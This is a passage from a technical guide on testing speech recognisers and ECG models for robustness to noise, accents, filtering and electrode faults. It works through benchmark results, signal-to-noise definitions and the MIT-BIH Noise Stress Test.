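| 4 | 557% | 5% | 74 |

With one type of noise, transcription was only slightly worse, but the model solved far fewer maths problems. Zhang and colleagues conclude that noise harms reasoning more than perception. Part of the gap could have a simpler explanation, since one misheard number can spoil a maths answer but adds only one error to a transcript. The steady scores in the last column suggest that a model can answer many of those questions from fragments of the recording, or without hearing it properly at all. Running the same questions with silent audio would show how many it can answer without the recording.

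The number of noises is also a poor measure of severity. If each noise were as loud as the speech, one to four of them would give signal-to-noise ratios of 0, −3, −4.8 and −6 dB. Zhang and colleagues describe matching the levels this way, but then fix the scaling factor at 1, which would leave each noise as loud as it was recorded. They also clip peaks that exceed the limit, so the heavier settings probably contain distortion as well as noise.

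They also found that voice-like sounds, such as children playing, did more harm than mechanical noise, and that standard noise suppression often made the results worse. A tester should therefore run a device like the doorbell with its noise suppression both on and off.

A small loss in noise can be misleading when the score on clean speech is already poor. In *PolySpeech-100* (2026), Fun-Audio-Chat's score fell by 19.1% in heavy noise for widely spoken languages. Step-Audio-2's fell by only 2.9% for a harder group of languages, largely because it was already near the 25% expected from guessing. The loss also depends on the task. Two models in *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) kept their accuracy in white noise down to 0 dB, but they were answering questions about sounds and speakers, which doesn't require hearing every word.

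A model would be more useful if it could detect when a recording is too poor to transcribe. *Audio LLMs Know When They Can't Hear You* (2026) compares models' predictions of their own transcription errors with the actual errors and finds the predictions unreliable. A small added predictor does better, using the output of the model's audio encoder, which processes the sound before any text is generated. In the doorbell, such a predictor could trigger a request to repeat the message. The tester would then also have to count how often the doorbell asks for a repeat when the transcript was already correct.

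## Accents and speaker groups

Testers can't record an accent on its own and mix it with any voice, as they can with street noise. An accent changes a person's vowels and consonants, the rhythm of their speech and the way their pitch moves. It often comes with a dialect, which also differs in grammar and vocabulary, as Del Rio and colleagues explain. These changes depend on the words, so adding one fixed signal to every sentence can't imitate them. For example, if a speaker pronounces "leave" like "live", the difference appears only in words with that vowel.

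Accent is therefore a natural shift. A speaker usually can't record the same message again without their accent, so the tester has to compare groups of people, who may differ in other ways too. Accent also has no natural severity scale. A 10 dB drop in signal-to-noise ratio means the same for every voice, but a Scottish accent is strong to a listener in Texas and ordinary to one in Glasgow. Measuring accent strength by the recogniser's own error rate would be circular.

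Developers often don't test speech recognisers on different varieties of English. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) examined how the developers of 16 prominent recognisers had evaluated them in English. Only 7 of the 24 benchmark families they used took several varieties into account.

### Real speakers, shared texts and artificial accents

| Way to test | What stays the same | What else may differ |
|---|---|---|
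| recordings of people talking freely | only what the designers match | microphone, topic, fluency, wrong accent labels |
| many speakers reading the same text | the words | microphone, reading skill, wrong accent labels |
| synthetic voices | words, recording quality, often speaking style | naturalness, and how well the synthesiser imitates the accent |
| accent conversion | words, and the voice if the method works | damage from the processing |

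Unscripted speech is closest to ordinary use, but comparisons are easy to get wrong. *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) reports a word error rate of about 38% for a large Whisper model, compared with 3% on LibriSpeech, a standard set of English audiobooks. The recordings, texts and transcribers differed as well as the accent, so the 35-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of accent.

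*AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) controls for more of this. Speakers representing 14 English accents role-played customer calls based on 16 scenarios, producing 129 hours of speech on comparable topics. The gap between the accents recognised best and worst was still large, even for recognisers that performed well on average.

Fluency is harder to match. *Beyond WER* (2026) cites earlier studies in which language learners used fillers such as "um" more than twice as often as native speakers, and Whisper recognised only 56% of disfluent words correctly. A recogniser that handles every vowel well could still do worse on learners' speech than on native speakers'.

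Having every speaker read the same text removes differences in topic and most differences in wording. Together AI's *how speech models fail* tested 15 models on San Francisco street names spoken by 78 people in the US. Across the models, accuracy was 64% for people who spoke only English and 46% for those whose primary language was not English. Street names are hard to recognise because a speaker may not know the local pronunciation and the rest of the sentence offers few clues to the name.

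With synthetic voices, the tester can keep even the speaking style constant. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) tested two voice systems on spoken comprehension questions. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 answered 93.8% correctly in General American voices and 88.1% in Mandarin-accented ones, and the other system's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 89.8%. However, synthetic Mandarin accents may differ from those of real speakers, and Tay and colleagues found that synthetic speech can make recognisers look better than they are.

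Some synthesisers have a control for accent strength that resembles a severity scale. In *Accent Vector* (2026), turning it up raised Whisper's error rate but also slightly lowered the voice's predicted naturalness, so some of the extra errors may come from poorer synthesis rather than the accent.

Accent conversion starts from real recordings. *Disentangling segmental and prosodic factors to non-native speech comprehensibility* (2024) separates speech into its individual sounds, its prosody (rhythm and melody) and the quality of the voice, then recombines them. A tester could use this to find out whether unfamiliar vowels or unfamiliar rhythm cause a model's errors. The researchers first confirmed that listeners found the original non-native speech harder to understand than the native speech, then checked that the difference remained after their system rebuilt both. A test that uses conversion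 needs the second check because the processing itself could cause errors.

### Accented English in Speech Robust Bench

*Speech Robust Bench* simulates noise and echo but uses real recordings for accents. They come from Common Voice, a collection of sentences recorded by volunteers. English clips needed an accent label other than American and a score of at least 3.4 from DNSMOS, a neural network that predicts how listeners would rate sound quality. This left 640 clips, about a quarter with South Asian accents and another quarter with British accents.

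The benchmark subtracts each model's word error rate on LibriSpeech from its rate on these clips. The last column adds the published difference to the published LibriSpeech rate to recover the rate on these clips.

| Model | LibriSpeech | Rise on accented clips | Accented clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 1.6% | 3.8 points | 5.4% |
| Canary 1B | 1.7% | 4.6 points | 6.3% |
| Whisper large-v2 | 3.9% | 3.7 points | 7.6% |
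| Whisper tiny | 8.2% | 13.9 points | 22.1% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 3.0% | 20.0 points | 23.0% |

Whisper large-v2 has the smallest rise in error rate, but Parakeet makes fewer errors on the accented clips. Parakeet would serve people with these accents better, so a report should give the error rate as well as the rise.

The quality threshold removes noisy clips, but the remaining volunteer recordings still differ from studio audiobooks. This version of wav2vec was trained on 960 hours of LibriSpeech audiobooks, so part of its 20-point rise may come from the change in recording conditions. Canary's training data, by contrast, included English recordings from Common Voice. American clips from Common Voice that pass the same threshold would be a fairer baseline. The threshold could also introduce bias if DNSMOS gives lower scores to unfamiliar accents, because it would then remove some of the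 speakers who are hardest to transcribe.

### A word error rate above 200%

Canary had the lowest error rate of the Spanish models on clean audiobooks, at 3.2%. On accented Spanish, its error rate rose by 205 percentage points, to about 208%. Whisper large-v2's error rate rose by 2 percentage points on the same data, so bad recordings or wrong transcripts can't be the main cause of Canary's increase.

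The two obvious explanations are that Canary wrote English instead of Spanish, or that it got stuck in a loop and repeated a phrase many times. *Speech Robust Bench* does not break the errors down into wrong, missing and added words, but the total helps narrow the choice. Wrong and missing words together can't exceed the number of words spoken, so they account for at most 100 of the 208 points. Added words must account for at least the other 108, which is more than one for every word spoken.

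Wrong-language output alone would rarely produce that many errors. If the model produced an English sentence about as long as the Spanish one, nearly every word would be wrong but few would be extra, giving an error rate near 100%. It is easy to set the wrong language by accident, since *canary-1b* assumes English when it receives only a list of audio files, according to NVIDIA's model card. But the low error rate on Spanish audiobooks shows that the language setting was right for at least those recordings.

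Even rare loops can add enough words to produce a word error rate of 208%. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) found that a single clip can make Whisper produce hundreds of copies of one token (a word or part of a word). Suppose each sentence has 10 words and a loop adds 300 more. Suppose also that Canary gets 4% of words wrong on all other clips, its rate on an earlier Common Voice test in Spanish according to the model card. Loops in about 7% of the clips would then bring the total error rate to 208%.

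Related models do get stuck in loops, repeating the same words, when part of the audio is missing. When *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) masked 30% of the audio in English recordings, repetition accounted for 86% of the words that Whisper small added. The share was 30% for a different Canary model, which uses a large language model to write the transcript. Decoding settings, which control how a model picks its next word and when it stops, can make loops much worse. *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR* (2026) first measured a character error rate of 104% for Whisper small on speech from people with impaired articulation. The rate fell by 26 percentage points after the study blocked repeated phrases, searched more widely for the best transcript and limited the transcript's length based on the recording's duration.

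Looping is therefore the more likely explanation, perhaps combined with the wrong language, but only Canary's transcripts could confirm it. A tester who gets such a figure should read the ten worst transcripts and calculate the median per-clip error rate, which a few loops barely affect.

The figure also distorts the benchmark's ranking. Canary comes last of six models when results are averaged over all seven types of non-adversarial test in Spanish, but second when the accent test is excluded.

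### Results by language and sex

*Speech Robust Bench* concludes that multilingual models are generally more robust in English than in Spanish. In real background noise, Whisper large-v2's error rate rose by 2.0 points on English audiobooks and 7.4 on Spanish ones, and Canary's rose by 3.0 and 9.6. One exception is room echo, which raised Whisper's error rate by 3.0 points in English and 2.0 in Spanish. Training data is one plausible reason for the overall difference. The public part of Canary's training data contained 25,500 hours of English and 1,400 of Spanish. But the audiobooks and readers also differ between the languages.

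For sex, the benchmark takes the logarithm of a ratio:

$$\log_2 \frac{\mathrm{WER}_{\text{women}}}{\mathrm{WER}_{\text{men}}}$$

A value of 0 means women and men have equal error rates, and 1 means the rate for women is twice the rate for men. Rates of 12% for women and 10% for men give 0.26.

On average, the models did worse for women on LibriSpeech and the Spanish audiobooks, but worse for men on TED talks, Common Voice and the AMI meetings. Canary's largest gender gap was in Spanish, where it did worse for women. According to its model card, however, its error rate on another English dataset was 12.9% for women and 14.6% for men.

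Such reversals aren't surprising with so few speakers. LibriSpeech's test set has 20 women and 20 men, and the TED test has 6 women and 10 men. One woman with a poor microphone or a difficult topic could change the TED result, even if she spoke many sentences. The uncertainty depends mainly on the number of speakers, so testers should calculate an error rate for each person before comparing groups. The same model card lists an error rate of 127% for a group labelled "Other", based on only 33 utterances.

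### One set of accents, three groupings

*RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, which Ayllon and colleagues published in July 2026, has 230 clips from online videos, ten for each of 23 English accents. Google's Gemini assigned the accent labels, and at least three people checked each label and transcript. The benchmark groups the accents in three ways:

- **Native and non-native** English.
- **Standard American** and everything else.
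- **Kachru's Three Circles**, a scheme from linguistics that separates native English, English as a second language (as in India, Nigeria or the Philippines) and English as a foreign language.

The gap between native and non-native speech ranged from 2.15 points for ElevenLabs' Scribe to 8.04 for AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro. The gap between standard American and all other accents was smaller, because the other accents include native ones that recognisers handle well. The Three Circles showed that second-language English was the hardest group for many models. The ten best systems had error rates of 6.6% to 13.0% on it, compared with 4.4% to 7.0% on native English.

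For example, suppose a speech recogniser has an error rate of 5% for American, British, Irish and Australian speakers, 11% for Indian speakers and 8% for Chinese speakers, with equal amounts of speech from each group.

| Grouping | Error rates | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| American / all others | 5% / 6.8% | 1.8 points |
| native / non-native | 5% / 9.5% | 4.5 points |
| native / second language / foreign | 5% / 11% / 8% | 6 points |

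If the allowed gap were 4 points, the recogniser would pass under the first grouping and fail under the other two. Adding New Zealand speakers at 5% would shrink the first gap further without improving recognition for Indian users. The tester should therefore choose the groups based on who will use the system, before seeing any scores, and also report each accent separately.

Native speech can also be hard to recognise. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) includes Scottish English among its six challenging accents, with ten hours of speech for each. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* has less than three minutes per accent, which is enough to compare broad groups but too little to rank recognisers on a single accent such as Nigerian English. Its videos also differ in topic and microphone. Ayllon and colleagues think the gap for second-language English probably arises because training data is mostly native speech, but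 they did not test this.

### When accent and noise combine

Background noise can cause more errors when the recogniser is less familiar with the speaker's accent. Suppose a courier at the doorbell says "I'll leave the parcel", pronouncing "leave" like "live". In a quiet street, the recogniser can use the word "parcel" to work out which verb was meant. If a lorry drowns out "parcel", the recogniser may get both words wrong, whereas with a more familiar accent it would miss only "parcel".

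Suppose that a test of many such messages gives these word error rates:

| | Quiet | Traffic noise at 5 dB |
|---|---|---|
| familiar accent | 5% | 9% |
| unfamiliar accent | 8% | 20% |

Noise alone adds 4 points and accent alone adds 3, so simple addition predicts 5 + 4 + 3 = 12% for the two together. The measured rate is 20%, and the extra 8 points are the *interaction*:

$$20 - 9 - 8 + 5 = 8$$

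Noise raises the second group's error rate by 12 percentage points, from 8% to 20%, but the first group's by only 4, from 5% to 9%. If noise multiplied both groups' errors by the same factor (9/5, or 1.8), the second group's rate would be only 14.4%. A tester who tried the noise only on familiar accents, and unfamiliar accents only in quiet, would miss most of the problem.

Real systems don't always follow this pattern. *τ-Voice* (2026) added noise, accents and realistic turn-taking to simulated customer calls, first separately and then together. The separate losses in task completion added up to 16 points for both Google's and xAI's voice agents. The combined loss was 15 points for Google's agent but only 10 for xAI's. The size of the interaction should therefore be measured for each system.

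To measure it for the doorbell, the tester can record the same messages from both groups with the same microphone in a quiet room, then mix in the same noise at the same signal-to-noise ratio. Clips that volunteers recorded at home would be less suitable because one group's clips may already contain more noise. Their mixes would then be noisier than the labelled ratio, and the tester could mistake that difference for an effect of accent.

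## Power-line, movement and muscle noise in ECG signals

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the small voltages that the beating heart produces on the skin. A tester can add most disturbances to this signal at a chosen signal-to-noise ratio, as when adding noise to speech. But ECG recorders filter their signals heavily, and the filter may remove a disturbance before it reaches the model. A noise test can therefore give opposite results depending on whether the tester adds the noise before or after the filter.

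### The trace and its disturbances

Every normal heartbeat produces the same pattern in an ECG. The P wave, a small bump, appears when the heart's upper chambers activate. The tall, narrow QRS complex follows when the main chambers activate, and its highest point is the R peak. The ST segment, a nearly level stretch, comes next, followed by the T wave, which marks the recovery of the main chambers. The time from one R peak to the next gives the rhythm.

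A *lead* is one such trace, calculated from the voltages at two or more electrodes. The standard hospital ECG has twelve leads from ten electrodes. *LVCG* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats the leads as views of the same electrical activity from different directions. The signal is tiny, between 10 µV and 4 mV according to *Adaptive Interference Cancellation of ECG Signals*.

| Disturbance | Cause | Main frequencies | What it can imitate or hide |
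|---|---|---|---|
| power-line interference | mains electricity near the patient and cables | 50 or 60 Hz and odd multiples | hides small waves and the exact start and end of larger ones |
| baseline wander | breathing, movement, chemistry between electrode and skin | below about 0.7 Hz | imitates or hides a raised or lowered ST segment, a sign of poor blood supply to the heart |
| muscle noise | tense or shivering muscles | about 20 Hz upwards | hides P waves, whose absence is a sign of atrial fibrillation |
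| electrode motion | pulling or pressing on an electrode | same range as the heartbeat | imitates extra heartbeats |
| lost lead | detached electrode, broken cable | none (a flat line) | hides findings that appear only in that lead |
| swapped leads | electrodes in each other's places | same as the heartbeat | turns waves upside down, which can imitate disease |

Sources differ on the frequency of baseline wander. *Robustness of electrocardiogram signal quality indices* puts it at 0.1 to 0.2 Hz, while *Baseline wander and power-line interference elimination of ECG signals* gives 0 to 0.7 Hz. Muscle noise and mains interference overlap in frequency, as *Tremor suppression in ECG* points out, so filtering out one often affects the other.

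### Building power-line interference

An ECG amplifier subtracts the voltage at one electrode from the voltage at another, so mains voltage that reaches both equally should cancel. Levkov, Mihov and colleagues (2005), in *Removal of power-line interference from the ECG*, explain that some remains because the electrodes differ in impedance and stray currents flow through the patient and the cables. Commercial recorders can suppress the shared voltage by up to 120 dB in the laboratory, but Levkov and colleagues see no basis for claiming more than 60 to 70 dB in real use. At 60 dB, 0.1 V of mains voltage on the body leaves 0.1 mV in the trace, about the height of a small P wave.

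A realistic imitation needs more than a steady 50 Hz sine wave:

- **Frequency.** The mains runs at 50 or 60 Hz depending on the country, but not exactly. Levkov and colleagues note that standards in some countries allow a deviation of 1%, and that one study reported 3%, or 1.5 Hz on a 50 Hz supply.
- **Harmonics.** The interference also contains multiples of the mains frequency, nearly all of them odd. Many recorders cut off everything above 100 to 150 Hz, so the third harmonic is usually the only one that matters.
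- **Strength over time.** The interference grows or shrinks when the patient or a cable moves. In one of their tests, Levkov and colleagues let it rise from zero to 3.2 mV peak to peak at 0.2 mV per second.
- **Strength at each electrode.** A dry electrode picks up more than a fresh one.

For an electrode $e$, the tester can write this as

$$p_e(t) = a_e(t)\,\big[\sin\varphi(t) + h\,\sin(3\varphi(t) + \theta)\big], \qquad \varphi(t) = 2\pi\int_0^t f(u)\,du$$

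Here $a_e$ is the slowly changing strength at that electrode, $h$ is the relative size of the third harmonic, $\theta$ is its phase and $f$ is the slowly changing mains frequency. A common mistake is to write $\sin(2\pi f(t)\,t)$ instead of using the integral. If $f$ rises steadily from 50.0 to 50.2 Hz over ten seconds, that wave ends at 50.4 Hz, because the changing $f$ is multiplied by the growing $t$.

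The tester should add the interference at the electrodes and then calculate the leads. Three of the leads come from the arms and the left leg:

$$\text{I} = \text{left arm} - \text{right arm}, \qquad \text{II} = \text{left leg} - \text{right arm}, \qquad \text{III} = \text{left leg} - \text{left arm}$$

So leads I + III = II at every instant, for both the heartbeat and the interference. Generating separate interference for each lead breaks this rule and produces a recording that no set of electrodes could make.

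For a lead with a root-mean-square (RMS) level of 0.2 mV and a target signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 10 dB, the interference needs an RMS level of 0.2 × 10^(−10/20), or 0.063 mV. A sine wave's amplitude is √2 times its RMS level, so the sine needs an amplitude of about 0.089 mV. Adding a third harmonic at 20% of the main sine's amplitude raises the total power by 4%, so the tester has to reduce the main sine to 0.088 mV to stay at 10 dB. The tester should draw frequencies and strengths at random from realistic ranges, because searching for the most harmful interference within an SNR limit is a different kind of test.

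Railways in Germany, Austria, Switzerland, Norway and Sweden run on 16.7 Hz power, and their stations have public defibrillators. Christov and Iliev (2005), in *Public access defibrillation*, give a range of 15.69 to 17.36 Hz for this supply and report that it interferes with the device's automatic decision about whether to give a shock. The interference is hard to filter out because much of the heartbeat's energy is at the same frequencies. Dotsinsky (2005), in *Suppression of AC railway power-line interference in ECG signals*, also warns that it may compromise the detection of fibrillation. Tests for defibrillators in these stations should therefore treat 16.7 Hz interference as a separate family of perturbations from mains interference.

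### When a filter makes the test empty

Many recorders have a *notch filter*, which removes a narrow band around the mains frequency. If the tester adds a perfect 50 Hz sine wave and the notch filter then removes it, the model receives an almost clean ECG. Its score barely changes, but the test hasn't measured how well the model handles interference.

How much gets through depends on the exact frequency. For a standard second-order notch filter centred on $f_0$ with bandwidth $B$, the share of the amplitude that remains is

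$$|H(f)| = \frac{|f^2 - f_0^2|}{\sqrt{(f^2 - f_0^2)^2 + (Bf)^2}}$$

The table applies this to a filter that removes 49 to 51 Hz ($f_0$ = 50, $B$ = 2) and interference that enters at 10 dB. It does not account for the small part of the heartbeat that the filter also removes.

| Interference | Amplitude left | SNR after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 50.0 Hz | 0% | no interference left |
| 49.9 Hz | 10% | 30 dB |
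| 49.5 Hz (1% low) | 45% | 17 dB |
| 48.5 Hz (3% low) | 84% | 12 dB |
| 60 Hz | 99% | 10 dB |

The last row shows a recorder with its filter set for Europe (50 Hz) being used in the United States, where mains power is 60 Hz. The filter is on but removes almost none of the interference. This configuration error is realistic and easy to test, but a tester who adds only 50 Hz interference to a device with a 50 Hz filter would never find it.

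The filter can also distort the ECG itself. Levkov and colleagues added 50 Hz interference to an artificial, noise-free ECG and tried three notch filters. Only the narrowest, for 49.9 to 50.1 Hz, kept the distortion of the heartbeat acceptably low, and it took about 12 seconds to settle. It had to settle again whenever the mains frequency jumped by 0.2 Hz, even though the filter's centre moved with it. A standard hospital ECG lasts about 10 seconds, so the whole recording could fall within the settling time. Levkov and colleagues were promoting their own method, which measures the interference in the straight parts of the trace and subtracts it everywhere else. But Zhou and Zhang (2013), in *A hybrid approach to the simultaneous eliminating of power-line interference*, also note that notch filters often add false ripples next to steep parts of the signal, such as the QRS complex. The clean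 baseline should therefore pass through the same filter as the noisy data, or the tester will attribute the filter's distortion to mains interference.

Changing the sampling rate can alter the interference without any filter. A file with 100 samples per second can represent frequencies only up to 50 Hz. If a tester shrinks a 500 Hz recording by keeping every fifth sample, a 60 Hz wave doesn't disappear. At the remaining samples, it has exactly the same values as a 40 Hz wave:

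$$\cos\!\Big(2\pi \cdot 60 \cdot \frac{n}{100}\Big) = \cos\!\Big(2\pi \cdot 40 \cdot \frac{n}{100}\Big) \quad \text{for every whole number } n$$

If an ECG is downsampled to 100 Hz without a low-pass filter, 60 Hz interference shifts to 40 Hz, where a 60 Hz notch filter can't remove it and it overlaps with the QRS complex and muscle noise. The third harmonic, at 180 Hz, shifts to 20 Hz, which is worse. A proper resampling program first removes everything above 50 Hz, including the 60 Hz interference, so the test no longer measures robustness to it. Both outcomes occur in practice, so the tester should add the interference at the recorder's original sampling rate and then use the product's own resampling code.

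### Drift, muscle noise and faulty electrodes

The simplest way to simulate baseline wander is to add a slow sine wave at the rate of breathing. *Enhancing AI-Based ECG Delineation with Deep Learning Denoising Techniques* (2026) varies the wave's amplitude and frequency, lets it affect only some of the leads, and applies it to at least 60% of the recording. This is more realistic than one continuous wave in every lead, but real movement also causes jumps and irregular slopes, which recorded noise reproduces better.

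Testers often simulate muscle noise with random noise limited to a band of frequencies, but a recording can't represent frequencies above half its sampling rate. *Robust and Generalizable Atrial Fibrillation Detection from ECG Using Time-Frequency Fusion* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes muscle noise covering 20 to 500 Hz, but its recordings have 250 samples per second, which limits them to 125 Hz. The noise that reached the model therefore either covered a narrower band than described or had its higher frequencies folded back into lower ones.

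Electrode faults follow the same arithmetic as mains interference. Suppose the left-arm electrode moves and adds a voltage $n$. Lead I rises by $n$, lead III falls by $n$ and lead II doesn't change. The six chest leads all fall by $n/3$, because their reference is the average of the two arms and the left leg. One loose electrode thus disturbs eleven leads by different but fixed multiples of $n$. A twelve-lead model could use the undisturbed lead II to recognise the fault, but not in a test that adds unrelated noise to each lead.

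If a chest electrode falls off, only one lead fails, but if the left-arm electrode falls off, every lead except II loses part of its input. A common test sets two randomly chosen leads to zero. This imitates the loss of two chest electrodes fairly well, but not the loss of a limb electrode.

Swapping electrodes changes an ECG without adding noise. If a nurse swaps the two arm electrodes, lead I turns upside down and leads II and III trade places. The tester can reproduce this exactly by recalculating the leads. The patient's diagnosis stays the same, but the specification may define the correct output as a request to check the electrodes, like the doorbell's "view blocked".

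### The Noise Stress Test

The standard collection of recorded ECG noise is older than most of the field. Moody, Muldrow and Mark described the method in 1984, and their recordings are still available as PhysioNet's *MIT-BIH Noise Stress Test Database*. PhysioNet is a public archive of medical signals. The researchers fitted physically active volunteers with ordinary electrodes and recorders for long-term monitoring, but placed the electrodes on the limbs where the heartbeat didn't show. What remained was noise. They sorted it into three half-hour recordings:

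- **bw** contains mainly baseline wander.
- **ma** contains mainly muscle noise.
- **em** contains electrode motion, along with a good deal of wander and muscle noise.

The database also has 12 half-hour ECGs with noise already added, made from only two clean recordings (118 and 119) at signal-to-noise ratios of 24, 18, 12, 6, 0 and −6 dB. All 12 use the electrode-motion noise, which PhysioNet describes as the most troublesome kind because it can look like extra heartbeats and simple filters don't remove it easily. *ARTA* (2026), which measures the time between heartbeats during exercise, uses the same noise recording in its tests because its false spikes cause both missed beats and false detections.

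Each noisy ECG starts with five clean minutes, during which the analysis program can adapt to the patient. Two-minute noisy segments then alternate with two-minute clean ones. The clean segments let testers measure how quickly the program recovers from noise. The correct labels are those of the original ECG, so they are known even where noise makes the trace unreadable to people.

#### An SNR based on the height of the heartbeat

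The ordinary SNR uses the average power of the whole signal, which suits an ECG badly. If the heart rate doubles from 60 to 120 beats per minute and each beat keeps its shape, the average power doubles and the SNR rises by 3 dB, although no beat has become easier to find. The program that mixes the noise, which PhysioNet's *nst* documents, therefore measures the signal by the height of the QRS complex:

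1. Measure the height of each of the first 300 normal QRS complexes, from lowest to highest point, within 50 milliseconds of its marked position.
2. Drop the largest 5% and the smallest 5%, and average the rest to get the height $A$.
3. Set the signal power to $S = A^2/8$, which is the power of a sine wave of that height.
4. Cut the first 300 seconds of the noise into one-second pieces, and measure the RMS level of each around its own average.
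5. Drop the extremes as before, average the rest and square the result to get the noise power $N$.
6. Solve $\mathrm{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\big(S/(N g^2)\big)$ for the gain $g$, separately for each lead.

Suppose that the QRS complexes are 1.6 mV high, so that $S$ is 0.32 mV², and that the RMS level of the whole trace is 0.2 mV as before.

| Level by QRS height | RMS level of the noise | Level by average power |
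|---|---|---|
| 24 dB | 0.04 mV | 15 dB |
| 18 dB | 0.07 mV | 9 dB |
| 12 dB | 0.14 mV | 3 dB |
| 6 dB | 0.28 mV | −3 dB |
| 0 dB | 0.57 mV | −9 dB |
| −6 dB | 1.13 mV | −15 dB |

For this ECG, the two definitions differ by 9 dB, which is more than the step between neighbouring levels of the test. If a paper reports "10 dB" without defining the signal power, readers can't tell whether the noise was mild or severe.

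Step 4 also gives less weight to slow drift, which changes little within one second. For a 0.2 Hz sine wave, the method counts only about a tenth of the real power. PhysioNet justifies this on the grounds that very slow noise is common and usually harmless to programs that detect heartbeats. But slow drift is one of the most harmful disturbances for a model that assesses the ST segment, so the tester should also report the drift's amplitude in millivolts.

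#### Objections and reporting rules

PhysioNet's *Noise stress testing* names two main criticisms: not all noise is additive, and the added noise may differ from noise in the clinic. It calls both "formally irrefutable" but says that most of the troublesome noise is additive in practice, and that the recorded noise closely matches noise in ordinary long-term ECGs in appearance and frequency content.

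The reply is convincing for muscle noise and moderate electrode motion, but it doesn't cover a detached electrode or an overloaded amplifier, which need separate perturbation families. Adding noise to a resting patient's ECG also leaves out the body's response to movement. A person who moves enough to shake the electrodes usually has a faster heartbeat, and in some patients exertion reduces the heart's blood supply. Similarly, adding street noise to studio speech leaves out the way people raise their voices in noisy places.

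A more practical weakness is that the ready-made ECGs come from two recordings, so performance on them is weak evidence of performance on patients with other heart conditions. PhysioNet's program can add the same noise to any ECG. PhysioNet recommends choosing recordings on which the analyser makes few or no errors before noise is added, so that any new errors come from the noise. It also recommends including cases where some leads are noisier than others.

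EC38, an American standard for long-term ECG recorders, required manufacturers to report their results on the 12 recordings but did not require any particular level of performance. PhysioNet's description refers to EC38, but the international standard IEC 60601-2-47 has since replaced it and now sets the requirements for manufacturers.

The field also shares only thirty minutes of each kind of noise. *TolerantECG* (Nguyen, Pham et al., 2025) used these recordings at −10 to 0 dB to train a general-purpose ECG model. If someone then tests that model with the same recordings, a good score may partly reflect familiarity with that noise, as with ImageNet-C and models trained on web images. Developers who train and test with these recordings should reserve part of each, such as the last ten minutes, for testing.

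### Noise from the device under test

The volunteers in the 1984 recordings wore adhesive electrodes with wires. A watch, chest strap or patch moves differently on the skin and has different electronics, so the tester needs noise recorded with the device being tested. It may be impossible to place the device where it doesn't pick up the heartbeat. A watch, for example, has to touch both arms to record anything.

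*ECGNExT*, a free program from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, implements the method in Galeotti and Scully's 2018 paper *A method to extract realistic artifacts from electrocardiogram recordings for robust algorithm testing*. The tester records people wearing an ECG device while they move, then supplies the noisy ECG and the position of every R peak. The program removes the QRS complexes, leaving an estimate of the device's noise that the tester can add to clean ECGs. A clinical evaluation followed in 2024. The FDA states that using the program brings no advantage in its decisions on devices.

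R peaks are hardest to locate where the noise is strongest, so a second, better-attached recorder worn at the same time would help. The tester should also check the extracted noise for any remaining P and T waves, which would appear as extra waves in the clean ECG and could imitate a rhythm disorder that the patient doesn't have.

Optical pulse sensors, used in most watches and finger clips, need device-specific noise even more. They shine light into the skin and measure how much returns, which changes slightly as each heartbeat pushes blood through. The Noise Stress Test recordings don't apply because these sensors have no electrodes. Their noise depends on the colour of the light, the tightness of the strap, the position on the body, the wearer's skin and the software that filters out movement. Someone who runs at 160 steps per minute can produce a movement signal that looks like a pulse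 of 160 beats per minute. Room light can also leak in under a loose strap. A lamp on a 50 Hz supply flickers 100 times per second, and a sensor that takes 33 readings per second without compensating for the flicker would record a 1 Hz wave, the same as a pulse of 60. No general formula covers all of these effects, so testers should record the actual device on people who sit, walk, run and type, with a chest ECG as the reference for the true pulse.

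### What noise does to ECG models

In *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise*, Venton, Harris and colleagues (2021) carried out an early systematic test of how well deep learning copes with ECG noise. They used ECGs from 2,678 people with atrial fibrillation, a lowered ST segment or a normal heart. They filtered every ECG, including with a notch filter from 49 to 51 Hz, then added noise from the Noise Stress Test at 5 to 10 dB. They converted one lead into images in two different ways and classified the images with ResNet-50.

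The model reached F1 scores of 0.70 and 0.79 for the two kinds of picture when it was trained and tested on clean data. Its F1 score fell by up to 0.18 when it was trained on clean data and tested on noisy data, but by less than 0.05 when it was trained on noisy data and tested on clean data. Venton and colleagues therefore recommend training with noise unless the developer knows how the incoming data will be filtered. The model is now old, but the result is still a useful warning against training only on clean recordings.

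Their comparison between kinds of noise is less reliable. Baseline wander lowered the score by under 0.04, while electrode motion and muscle noise (which they call "motion artefact") lowered it by about 0.1 with one kind of picture and 0.2 with the other. They calculated the gain for all three noises combined but also used it for each noise alone, so a single noise was usually weaker than the stated 5 to 10 dB, by an amount that varied by kind. Baseline wander may have had a small effect partly because less of it was added.

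#### Results from 2026

*TRACE* (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models on three collections of 12-lead ECGs. The table shows the F1 scores of six of these models on PTB-XL, a large public collection. Scores are percentages, averaged over the diagnoses.

| Model | Clean | Random noise | Drift | Two leads lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 71.9 | 71.8 | 27.6 | 62.1 |
| Transformer1D | 70.3 | 70.2 | 46.0 | 66.2 |
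| MAE | 68.9 | 68.9 | 59.3 | 66.7 |
| HeartLang | 68.8 | 67.6 | 21.8 | 55.2 |
| ECGFounder | 71.2 | 67.9 | 66.5 | 67.2 |
| TRACE | 72.6 | 72.1 | 52.1 | 67.3 |

The models are within four points of each other on clean data but up to 45 points apart under drift. ECGFounder, trained on more than ten million recordings, lost only 5 points under drift. Jia and colleagues attribute the robustness of their model, TRACE, to its design. TRACE ranked first on this collection with random noise and with missing leads, but it lost 20 points under drift, and three of the other nine models did better there.

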